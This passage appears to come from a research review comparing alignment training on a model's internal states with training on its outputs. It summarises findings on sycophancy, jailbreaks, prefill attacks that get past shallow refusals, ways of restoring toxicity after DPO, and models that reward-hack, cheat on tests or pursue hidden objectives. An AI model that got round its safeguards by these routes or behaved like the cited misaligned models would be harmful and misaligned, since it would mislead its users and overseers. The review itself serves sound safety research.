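Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching the states would help. They ran the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on wrapped prompts while overwriting its states with those from the clean prompts, at every layer and every token of the prompt. This simulates a model that has reduced the ACT loss to zero. The model avoided sycophancy 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without the intervention. Overwriting the states at a single layer gave 65 percent.

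Actual training with ACT fell well short of that, with the same model avoiding sycophancy 64 percent of the time. One possible reason is that ACT trained only the states at the shared ending, because training on every token had proved unstable. It did not constrain the states at the words "I think it's Sydney", so the model could still draw on them while writing its answer.

Irpan and colleagues trained models to resist sycophancy on three collections of questions, then tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a user suggesting a wrong answer. ACT and BCT performed about equally well across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. ACT tended to reduce sycophancy slightly more, and BCT tended to raise general accuracy slightly more.

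The methods differed on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The training data contained harmful requests that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were wrapped. The tests used other collections of requests, with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
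|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both losses together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Attacks succeeded 32.4 percentage points less often against BCT than against ACT, but ACT answered 12.8 percentage points more of the harmless requests. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, ACT would be the better choice only if a wrongful refusal were more than two and a half times as bad as a successful attack. The harmless requests looked harmful, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference in refusals. The comparison also used only 191 of these requests, and the two methods' 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly.

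This trade-off depended partly on the settings. Irpan and colleagues chose each method's learning rate using a score that combined safety and helpfulness on validation data. Other BCT runs reduced attacks less but also caused fewer refusals, so one pair of numbers doesn't show the full range of BCT's results. The combined run is hard to interpret because the weight on the ACT loss was only 0.0001, and the researchers suspect that BCT dominated the training.

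The two methods seem to work differently inside the model. During sycophancy training on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, BCT moved the internal states for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the model's answers became more consistent. ACT kept the states close but hardly reduced the BCT loss. In this case, the model could learn to ignore the user's opinion without processing the two prompts the same way.

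Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to be too difficult to train or to clearly outperform BCT, but they write, "This expectation was wrong." One of the team, Alex Turner, had earlier reported that steering generalised better than fine-tuning, so the researchers had no obvious bias against internal methods.

### When the starting model is already bad

Consistency training copies the model's own behaviour on clean prompts, so it works best when that behaviour is good. In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model behaved well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead started from models they had trained to misbehave. They compared seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT, on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

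Across the seven methods, consistency training generally reduced two of the four kinds of misbehaviour, emergent misalignment and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). But every method, including ACT and BCT, increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Sycophancy fell in 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method.

The fourth case resembles the toy example of harm and rudeness. Africa and Mani trained models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambience were correlated with certain ratings, then tested them on reviews in which that correlation was reversed. A model that relied on these mentions would get the test reviews wrong. Consistency training had little overall effect on these errors.

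The rise in sycophancy is harder to explain, because Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT both reduced it. Africa and Mani argue that pressure to be consistent weakens brittle misbehaviour and strengthens stable misbehaviour. In their experiments, the models had learned sycophancy by confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic questions, so this sycophancy may have been more stable than the kind Irpan and colleagues reduced.

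The type of cue also matters. The sycophancy tests by Irpan and colleagues used new questions, but in both training and testing the user simply suggested a wrong answer. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist one kind of misleading cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. BCT reduced sycophancy on the unfamiliar cues in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT OSS 20B it made no significant difference on average, mainly because it made the model worse on the one cue with several turns of conversation.

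Imran and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning method that scores only whether the model's answer matches the cue. It rewards the model for choosing the suggested answer as often as it would have without the suggestion. This method reduced sycophancy on the unfamiliar cues in both models. It is still output-level training, so comparing only ACT and BCT can underestimate what output training can do. The study did not train a model with ACT, and it is still unknown whether ACT carries over to new kinds of cue.

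### Holding states or outputs in place

An internal loss can also protect good behaviour while the model learns something else. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared it with an output loss for this purpose in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model misaligned on other subjects too. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice but stay aligned elsewhere, and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to help.

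One method penalised changes in the model's states on those examples, averaging the squared difference from the original model over the hidden layers. Another penalised changes in next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both penalties used the same examples and original model, so neither method used extra information about good behaviour.

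The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-off between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere. Mixing the good examples into the training data didn't help, and giving them more weight protected alignment but made the model learn the medical task less well.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, users proposed answers that were always correct. The model got better at maths but also learned to confirm wrong answers, even on unrelated subjects such as capital cities and medicine. The researchers used corrections of users who got a capital city wrong as examples of good behaviour.

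Here the penalties on states and on outputs both looked promising, but a third method did best. It removed from each update the component along the gradient of the loss on the good examples, and needed no target for the internal states. The confidence intervals were wide even with six seeds, so the ranking could easily change.

These penalties test something weaker than Clark's hypothesis, because they only keep internal states where they are and don't move them towards honesty or any other trait. But they can help show whether regularisation explains an internal method's advantage. DPO's β already holds outputs in place. If holding states in place is generally no better, then an internal method that clearly beats a well-tuned DPO probably does so for some other reason.

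### Moral categories

The best evidence for the hypothesis so far comes from *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from prototype theory, the psychological theory that people understand a category through its central cases and judge other cases by how typical they are. For example, robbing a shop is a central case of theft, while keeping a borrowed pen is a marginal one. Someone who represents theft this way can recognise it in an unfamiliar form.

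Li and colleagues examined 23 language models and found that the models' internal states often did not separate opposed moral categories or reflect how typical a case was within its category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problem.

They then developed representational similarity optimisation, which trains a model's internal states to match the categories in human moral judgements, without applying a loss to its responses. BIRD instead copies the arrangement of another model's states.

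Li and colleagues trained models on the same 251,334 moral annotations with this internal training method and with standard output training. Output training taught the models the intended judgements better than internal training did, but it left their internal categories largely unchanged and made them more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Internal training made the models more robust, and this gain held across model sizes, benchmarks and attack strategies.

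The internally trained models did worse on the task they had trained on and better on a quite different one, as the hypothesis predicts. The shared annotations also avoid the main problem with Ackerman's comparison, in which only the internal loss used the persona prompts.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning on this many moral judgements damaged the models' earlier safety training. That would explain why output training made them more vulnerable to attacks, but not why internal training made them more robust than before. General caution could explain the increased robustness, because a model that refuses more requests of every kind also resists more attacks. BCT on Gemini produced a large gain in safety but also many more refusals, so interpreting the attack results requires knowing what share of harmless requests each model still answers.

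The two losses may also have used different parts of the annotations. A similarity loss compares many cases with one another and can use how typical each one is, while standard output training usually scores one response at a time. To separate the effect of comparisons from the effect of training internal states, an experimenter could train a model's outputs on comparisons, by asking which of two acts is a clearer case of theft. If that improved robustness just as much, the benefit would come from the comparisons, and a trainer could get it without a loss on internal states.

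Li, Teng and Wang (2026) had earlier tried a related approach on one model, Qwen3-8B, in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders to isolate moral features and changed the relationships between those features to match human judgements. The resulting model won 75 percent of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial benchmark. This makes it less likely that the later result depends on one particular way of changing internal states.

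### The comparisons side by side

The table gives results on the unfamiliar tests, except where it mentions the training task.

| Study | Test | Internal training | Output training | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wassname, first results | From maths to Reddit comments; accuracy relative to the untrained model | 1.063 to 1.091 | 1.006 | Single runs, little tuning, unreliable labels |
| wassname, tuning search | Best relative score on unfamiliar data | 1.229 | 1.276 | Best of many trials, chosen on the unfamiliar data |
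| wassname, later results | From unhelpful answers to illegal requests; accuracy | 15.7% to 88.8% | 21.5% | May reward general unhelpfulness |
| Ackerman | From true-or-false questions to conversation; judged more honest | 61% and 56% | 27% and 24% | Persona prompts informed only the internal loss |
| Irpan and colleagues | Sycophancy on new questions | About equal | About equal | Same kind of cue in training and testing |
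| Irpan and colleagues | Jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% succeed; 88.3% of harmless requests answered | 5.7% succeed; 75.5% answered | One setting per method |
| Africa and Mani | Sycophancy | Worse in most runs | Worse in most runs | Models deliberately trained to misbehave |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Alignment outside medicine | Behind the KL penalty and DPO | Best trade-off | Preserves behaviour instead of teaching it |
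| Azarbal and colleagues | Sycophancy after maths training | Promising | Promising | Wide confidence intervals |
| Li and colleagues | From moral judgements to adversarial prompts | More robust; smaller gains on the training task | Less robust; larger gains on the training task | Refusals and use of typicality could explain part of the gap |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Internal training did well on models with 1.1 billion and 13 billion parameters, and it did about as well as output training on sycophancy in models ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to Gemini.

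How far the test is from the training data might explain more. Internal training did best when the training and test tasks were very different, as when models trained on true-or-false questions were tested in conversation, or models trained on moral judgements were tested on adversarial prompts. It had no clear advantage when the test kept the same task and the same kind of cue. This is only a possible pattern, because Azarbal and colleagues also tested models far from the training task and found that the output methods did best. Training a model with ACT on one of the cues used by Imran and colleagues and testing it on the other five would be a fairly easy way to check, especially as BCT is already known to perform poorly on that test with one of the two models.

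## Does training outputs change what is inside?

Any training on outputs changes a model's internal states, because the states determine the outputs. Clark's hypothesis needs the stronger premise that output training can correct a model's behaviour but leave the computation behind the bad behaviour intact, so that a new situation can trigger it again. Experiments on toxic language and on refusals support this premise. Experiments on emergent misalignment are evidence against it, because training on a narrow set of answers changed features that affect the model's behaviour on many subjects.

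### Toxic language after DPO

The best-known example comes from a small, old model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons in each. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it then adds to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

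The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. A neuron therefore contributes much only when the state $x$ points in roughly the same direction as its key.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the probe's direction. Several of these neurons promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of their value vectors from the model's states made the model's text less toxic.

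The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Instead, tiny changes throughout the earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys. Multiplying seven of those keys by 10 brought the score back to 0.458 without making the text less fluent. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model discourages large changes to any one weight, and so favours this kind of solution.

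Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later disputed part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-wrote. They took the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, set the toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO, and changed nothing else. This achieved only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, of which slightly more than half moved away from toxicity and the others towards it.

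Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves toxic abilities "thinly masked", and that a small disruption anywhere in the network might bring them back. They may be right, but a change spread over so many neurons isn't necessarily fragile. Their experiment shows what produced the reduction in toxicity, but it doesn't show what would undo it.

A change can also involve many neurons and still be simple. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes an experiment that copied internal states from a preference-trained model into its untrained version at a single layer. Keeping only four components of those states, which accounted for about 15 percent of their variation, reproduced nearly all of training's effect. The two results are compatible, since thousands of neurons can each add a little along the same few directions.

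### Refusing in the first few words

Safety training can also be shallow in how far into an answer its effects reach, as distinct from which layers of the network it changes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without safety training as they read harmful answers. The models' next-token probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

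The opening words matter so much because a model without safety training can already continue a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of harmful requests, but only 2.1 percent when the experimenters started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version gave no harmful answers to the same requests under normal conditions, but when the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42 percent of the time.

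Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data do little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People don't write examples in which an assistant starts to explain how to build a bomb and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening for training to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In supervised fine-tuning, if the model already gives the correct token probability $p$, the loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of $1 - p$. Once a refusal has begun, the model can predict much of the rest, so the later tokens teach it less. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the starting model gives every token after some point a probability above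 $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities there is at most

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant. With ε at 0.01, this is about 0.14$C$. But in the models they tested, they treat probabilities of around 0.5 as already high, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum strength. This effect probably weakens learning on later tokens without stopping it.

Output training can teach a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer, if the training data include such cases. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42 to 3 percent after this training. With forty tokens, it fell from 57 to 4.5 percent. The model's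 general helpfulness dropped only slightly.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, achieved a similar effect with the standard DPO loss and the same preference pairs. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages, and replaced DPO's frozen reference model with the latest version after each stage. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, ordinary DPO lowered the log probability of each token by 3.3 on average, making each token about 27 times less likely. The staged version lowered it by 9.0, a factor of about 8,000. On three unfamiliar safety benchmarks, harmful answers fell from 23.5 to 9.9 percent, and the models still refused almost no harmless requests.

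*SAVeR²* (2026) similarly finds that a reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards differs greatly from the original model throughout its answers to safety questions. All of these measurements compare output probabilities, so they show that safety training can affect a whole answer, but not whether it removed the features that produce harmful answers.

### Erasing the difference

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization*, try to remove those features directly. They cite earlier research in which linear probes still found harmful directions in a model's states after output-level training. Their own method, REPO, uses the same kind of data as DPO, with a toxic and a harmless continuation for each prompt. A small network, the discriminator, learns to predict from the state at each token which kind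 of text the model is reading, and the language model learns to make this impossible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \ \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha) L_{\text{disc}}(\theta, \theta_d)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights and $\theta_d$ for the discriminator's. $L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's prediction error, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises changes in next-token probabilities on harmless text.

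The researchers compared REPO with DPO and two other internal methods, circuit breaking and RMU, which pushes the states for unwanted text towards a random direction. The table gives average toxicity on unfamiliar prompts, before and after the researchers tried to restore it by fine-tuning on ten toxic examples.

| Method | GPT-2 medium | After ten toxic examples | Gemma 2B | After ten toxic examples |
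|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.513 | | 0.486 | |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |

REPO did best throughout, but its lead over DPO was small unless the model was attacked. Its largest advantage was against an attack that adds text chosen to pull the model's internal states back towards the original model's. The attack raised toxicity to 0.660 in GPT-2 trained with DPO, compared with 0.208 in GPT-2 trained with REPO. On Gemma the gap was much smaller, with 0.269 for DPO and 0.217 for REPO.

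Scoring internal states can't be the whole explanation, because circuit breaking and RMU, which also do that, did worse than DPO on unfamiliar prompts. All three internal methods concentrated their changes in later layers than DPO did, so changing later layers didn't reliably mean less toxicity. REPO's changes were also concentrated on the toxic tokens. When the researchers averaged the states over short stretches of text before passing them to the discriminator, the changes became more diffuse and the results got worse.

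DPO scores each continuation as a whole, so some of REPO's advantage may come from getting a signal at every token. REPO also applies its discriminator at the last block of the network, where states and outputs are nearly the same. A useful experiment would give the discriminator the model's next-token probabilities instead. If that worked as well, the advantage would come from the token-by-token objective, and trainers could get it without scoring internal states.

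### What a probe can miss

The toxic directions that probes find after DPO are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem. A model that avoids toxic language may still need to recognise it, for example to answer an abusive message politely. The model might even use these directions to avoid toxic text. Lee and colleagues have stronger evidence because they reactivated the toxic neurons and the toxic text came back.

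A probe can also miss information in a model's states if it reads the wrong tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's states carry an increasingly clear signal that the answer is harmful. Probes read this signal well from the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which the experimenters inserted partway through the answer. The ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal.

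### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on their work and describes two controls that did not cause emergent misalignment: secure code, and insecure code that the conversation framed as educational. The second control suggests that learning to write insecure code isn't enough to make a model misbehave elsewhere.

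Wang and colleagues, who traced the effect to persona features, think it begins in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. On their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens one of these characters because doing so makes those answers more likely, but the model also picks up that character's other habits. One version of GPT-4o, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

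*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to fine-tuning eroding earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion can't explain that result, though it may contribute in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning four open-weight models on bad data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

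Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text connected with these features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the characters were in the model before fine-tuning.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests the change in internal states as a whole. The experimenters ran the original and the narrowly fine-tuned model on the same prompts and averaged the difference between their states at a layer:

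$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(h^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_\ell(x_i)\bigr)$$

Steering with this vector caused misalignment across a broad range of domains. So output training on narrow data had shifted internal states in a way that can cause misbehaviour on other subjects. This is strong evidence against any general claim that output training changes only surface behaviour.

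The internal change can also come before any visible change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data were bad, although their test found no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared once bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

### What a similarity score measures

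Researchers can also look for internal change by comparing all of a model's states before and after training. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained Gemma-2-27B by reinforcement learning on a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. One version earned rewards for moral actions and another for moral reasoning, graded by a second language model. A control version received random rewards. Some of the training prompts told the model to adopt an unethical persona.

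Singh then measured similarity with CKA, which Pogoncheff and Beyeler used as a loss in BIRD. Singh used it to compare how the original and trained models arrange the same prompts at each layer. CKA equals 1 when the two arrangements match.

Averaged over 46 layers, the CKA between the original model and the trained one was 0.82 after training on moral reasoning, 0.83 after training on moral actions, and 0.98 after training on random rewards. Unethical personas also had much less effect on the morally trained models in 205 written scenarios. These personas raised a score for unethical choices by 0.175 in the original model, compared with 0.030 after training on moral reasoning, 0.045 after training on moral actions, and 0.168 after training on random rewards.

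CKA measures how much the arrangement changed, but not whether the change was good or what it affected. Suppose a model has two unrelated features that vary equally across prompts. If training makes one of them 2.25 times as strong and does nothing else, CKA falls to 0.83, although the model has neither gained nor lost information. Suppose instead that one feature starts twice as strong as the other, and training replaces the weaker one with something unrelated. CKA is still 0.94, even though a feature has disappeared.

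Singh's morally trained models also got worse at judging ordinary moral questions, with accuracy falling from 78 to about 67 percent. The random rewards are a limited control because they push the model in no consistent direction, so their effects may largely cancel out. A consistent reward for something unrelated to morality, such as formal prose, might have changed CKA just as much. Singh acknowledges that the study lacks such a control.

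Other results show why similarity between internal states is a poor guide to behaviour. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training outputs on moral judgements left internal moral categories largely unchanged. BCT made answers more consistent while moving the corresponding internal states further apart.

Singh got better evidence by adding one direction from the morally trained model to the original model at layer 21. This produced 83 percent of the average gain in resistance from full training. Other layers and directions had no effect. But when the unethical persona was a named fictional character, the intervention produced only 29 percent of the gain, so this direction accounts for only part of what the model learned.

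Interventions also have limits. They show that changing a state can change behaviour, but training may have changed behaviour in a different way. A large enough intervention can break the model, as it did in Singh's experiment. And if steering fails, the model may still represent the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links unreliable steering to cases where individual examples point in different directions, so their average represents the behaviour poorly.

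### Shared features and local corrections

Training a model's outputs seems to change a shared feature when that change helps with most of the training examples at once and no easier change would be enough. Training on bad advice about thousands of different questions meets these conditions, because one malicious character makes all of the advice more likely. Training on insecure code requested for educational purposes does not, since a helpful assistant might write that code for a class.

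A local correction is more likely when the model already has most of the desired behaviour and needs only a small change to produce it. Refusals are the clearest case, because a few opening words can start one. A penalty for moving away from the original model probably also makes local corrections more likely, as Lee and colleagues suspected, though their experiment didn't vary the penalty.

A single training run on outputs can change part of what is inside a model and leave another part in place. Wang and colleagues took a model that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and tried to correct it by training one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. Both copies recovered, but the one trained on health advice was still more likely than the other to write insecure code. The health advice had apparently weakened the shared misaligned persona without fully removing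 the narrower habit of writing insecure code.

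## How far does output training generalise?

Output training can improve a model's behaviour on tasks very different from the training data. For example, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model for behaving well in conversations about health, and it then cheated less on coding tasks. In other experiments, the benefit disappeared during later training or did not extend to realistic tasks. These studies show how far output training can generalise, but none of them trained a model with a loss on internal states, so we can't tell from them whether internal training would have generalised further.

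### Teaching dishonest models to be honest

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (not the group that found the toxic persona feature) tried to make 32 dishonest models tell the truth. The best method was to fine-tune the models on data unrelated to the tests, training them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception. According to a research roundup, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, this raised average honesty from 27 to 52 percent, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65 percent.

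Steering the models towards honesty worked less well than fine-tuning them. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a forum post about newer steering methods, reports that steering in Anthropic's study reduced dishonest answers by about 15 percent. By the same measure, fine-tuning alone cut dishonesty by about 34 percent, from 73 to 48, and fine-tuning with prompts cut it by about 52 percent. The comparison is rough, since the figure for steering may cover only some of the tests. But *AxBench* (Wu, 2025) also found that prompting changed behaviour most effectively, followed by fine-tuning. Methods based on internal states did best only at detecting concepts.

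This is evidence about steering, not internal training. Ackerman found that steering and internal training had similar effects on honesty, but only in one model.

Activation steering's disadvantage may come partly from how researchers find the vector and where they add it. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one adapter to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then adds the difference between them to the model's weights. This raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 66 to 76 percent without reducing accuracy, while activation steering reduced accuracy at similar strengths. A version that changed only the bias terms still beat activation steering, even though activation steering also amounts to changing a bias term.

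Honesty training can also make a model more honest in very different situations without changing the rest of its behaviour. In *Spilling the Beans*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors in simple question-and-answer exchanges. When they later questioned the model about complex tasks in which it had a hidden objective, it usually admitted to having one. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objectives and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. The model still pursued the hidden objectives.

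### Censored models

A model trained to lie may not be a good stand-in for one that lies of its own accord. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Training a model to be honest can't make it reveal a truth it doesn't know.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. These models often give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have the knowledge. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, with ten answers per question. A fact counted as revealed if more of the model's answers stated it correctly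 than contradicted it.

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general honesty data raised the share of facts it revealed about censored topics from 26 to 73 percent. The training data was unrelated to those topics and couldn't have taught the model the facts, so the effect of training carried over to very different subject matter. This result supports the main finding of Anthropic's study.

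Some of the gain may have come from damaging the censorship rather than teaching honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of chat examples, also made the answers more truthful, though the honesty data worked better. When the researchers kept the same chat questions but used answers written by DeepSeek, honesty fell. Ordinary fine-tuning data can evidently raise or lower honesty, so a study of honesty training needs a control with ordinary data.

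Casademunt and colleagues also tried steering, at two depths in the network, but three other methods most reliably increased truthful answers: honesty fine-tuning, putting example conversations in the prompt, and having the model continue plain text without the chat format. Yet a probe could distinguish many of the truthful answers on censored topics from the untruthful ones. The probe was trained on unrelated statements, each given to the model once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. These models therefore have a direction that tracks truth, which an experimenter could use as a training target.

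### A better direction

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, dispute the idea that steering towards honesty is weak. They think earlier studies used poor contrasting examples and the wrong layers. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each user twice, once instructed to be truthful and once instructed to deflect. They used a classifier to separate the internal states from the two sets of answers, which gave them an honesty direction $v$, of length 1, and a threshold $m$.

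One of their methods changes a token's state $h$ only if it falls on the dishonest side of the threshold:

$$h' = h + (s - h \cdot v)\,v \quad \text{if } h \cdot v < m$$

This moves the state's component along $v$ to $s$, a target value typical of honest answers, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, honesty in a 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 53.6 to 81.2 percent, a drop of about 60 percent in dishonest answers. The same direction also raised honesty from 46.2 to 79.4 percent in a copy made misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

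But the method made the model less useful in general. A judge preferred the steered Llama's ordinary answers to the unsteered model's only about 9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss. A gentler version, which moves a state further the more dishonest it looks, reached 75.5 percent on MASK and won about 42 percent of these comparisons.

Herbster and colleagues compared their methods with uniform steering and the unsteered model, but not with a model fine-tuned on the honest answers to the same 50 scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether steering now matches output training. Their results do suggest that we can infer little from the weak steering in Anthropic's study about how useful a well-chosen internal target could be.

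### Rewarding good behaviour in 5 percent of the data

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the broadest gains from output training. They used a language model to generate conversations in which a good answer takes some judgement. In one, a user about to publish an article on turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a study the model cited earlier is real. Each conversation comes with criteria for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and training rewards answers that meet them.

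These conversations replaced 5 percent of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only. The model trained with the conversations scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and three declines were significant.

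A stricter test used only health conversations for the 5 percent. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one of them, which uses coding problems that can't be solved without cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The model also gained 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment, but that could easily have been chance.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations alone were responsible for the improvement by training another model on the same prompts but rewarding general helpfulness. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The improvement therefore came from rewarding the traits, using a reward computed only from text.

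The trained model became more cautious. It refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used real user data, so the headline figure probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. The error bars reflect differences between test questions, not between training runs. Many of the evaluations also measure honesty or caution, which the training rewarded directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the tests may share underlying traits with the training data, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. If a few traits govern behaviour across many situations, training those traits is a sensible way to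 influence behaviour in situations that nobody has listed.

The trained model's good behaviour was also harder to disrupt. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. The two models responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the trained model hadn't simply stopped following instructions. It also lost less of its alignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but that comparison was with a model that had had no reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

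### Explaining values before demonstrating them

A model that behaves well in conversation may still misbehave as an agent, when it carries out tasks with tools. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained in agentic tasks, according to the November 2025 roundup. Adding agentic prompts to the safety training removed this remaining misalignment.

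That fix requires the trainer to know which situations to include. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to shape a model's behaviour in agentic tasks using only ordinary conversations and an explanation of the intended values. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model keeps learning to predict text, here from documents written or chosen for a purpose. These documents discussed a model spec, which describes how a model should behave and why. The loss is still the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

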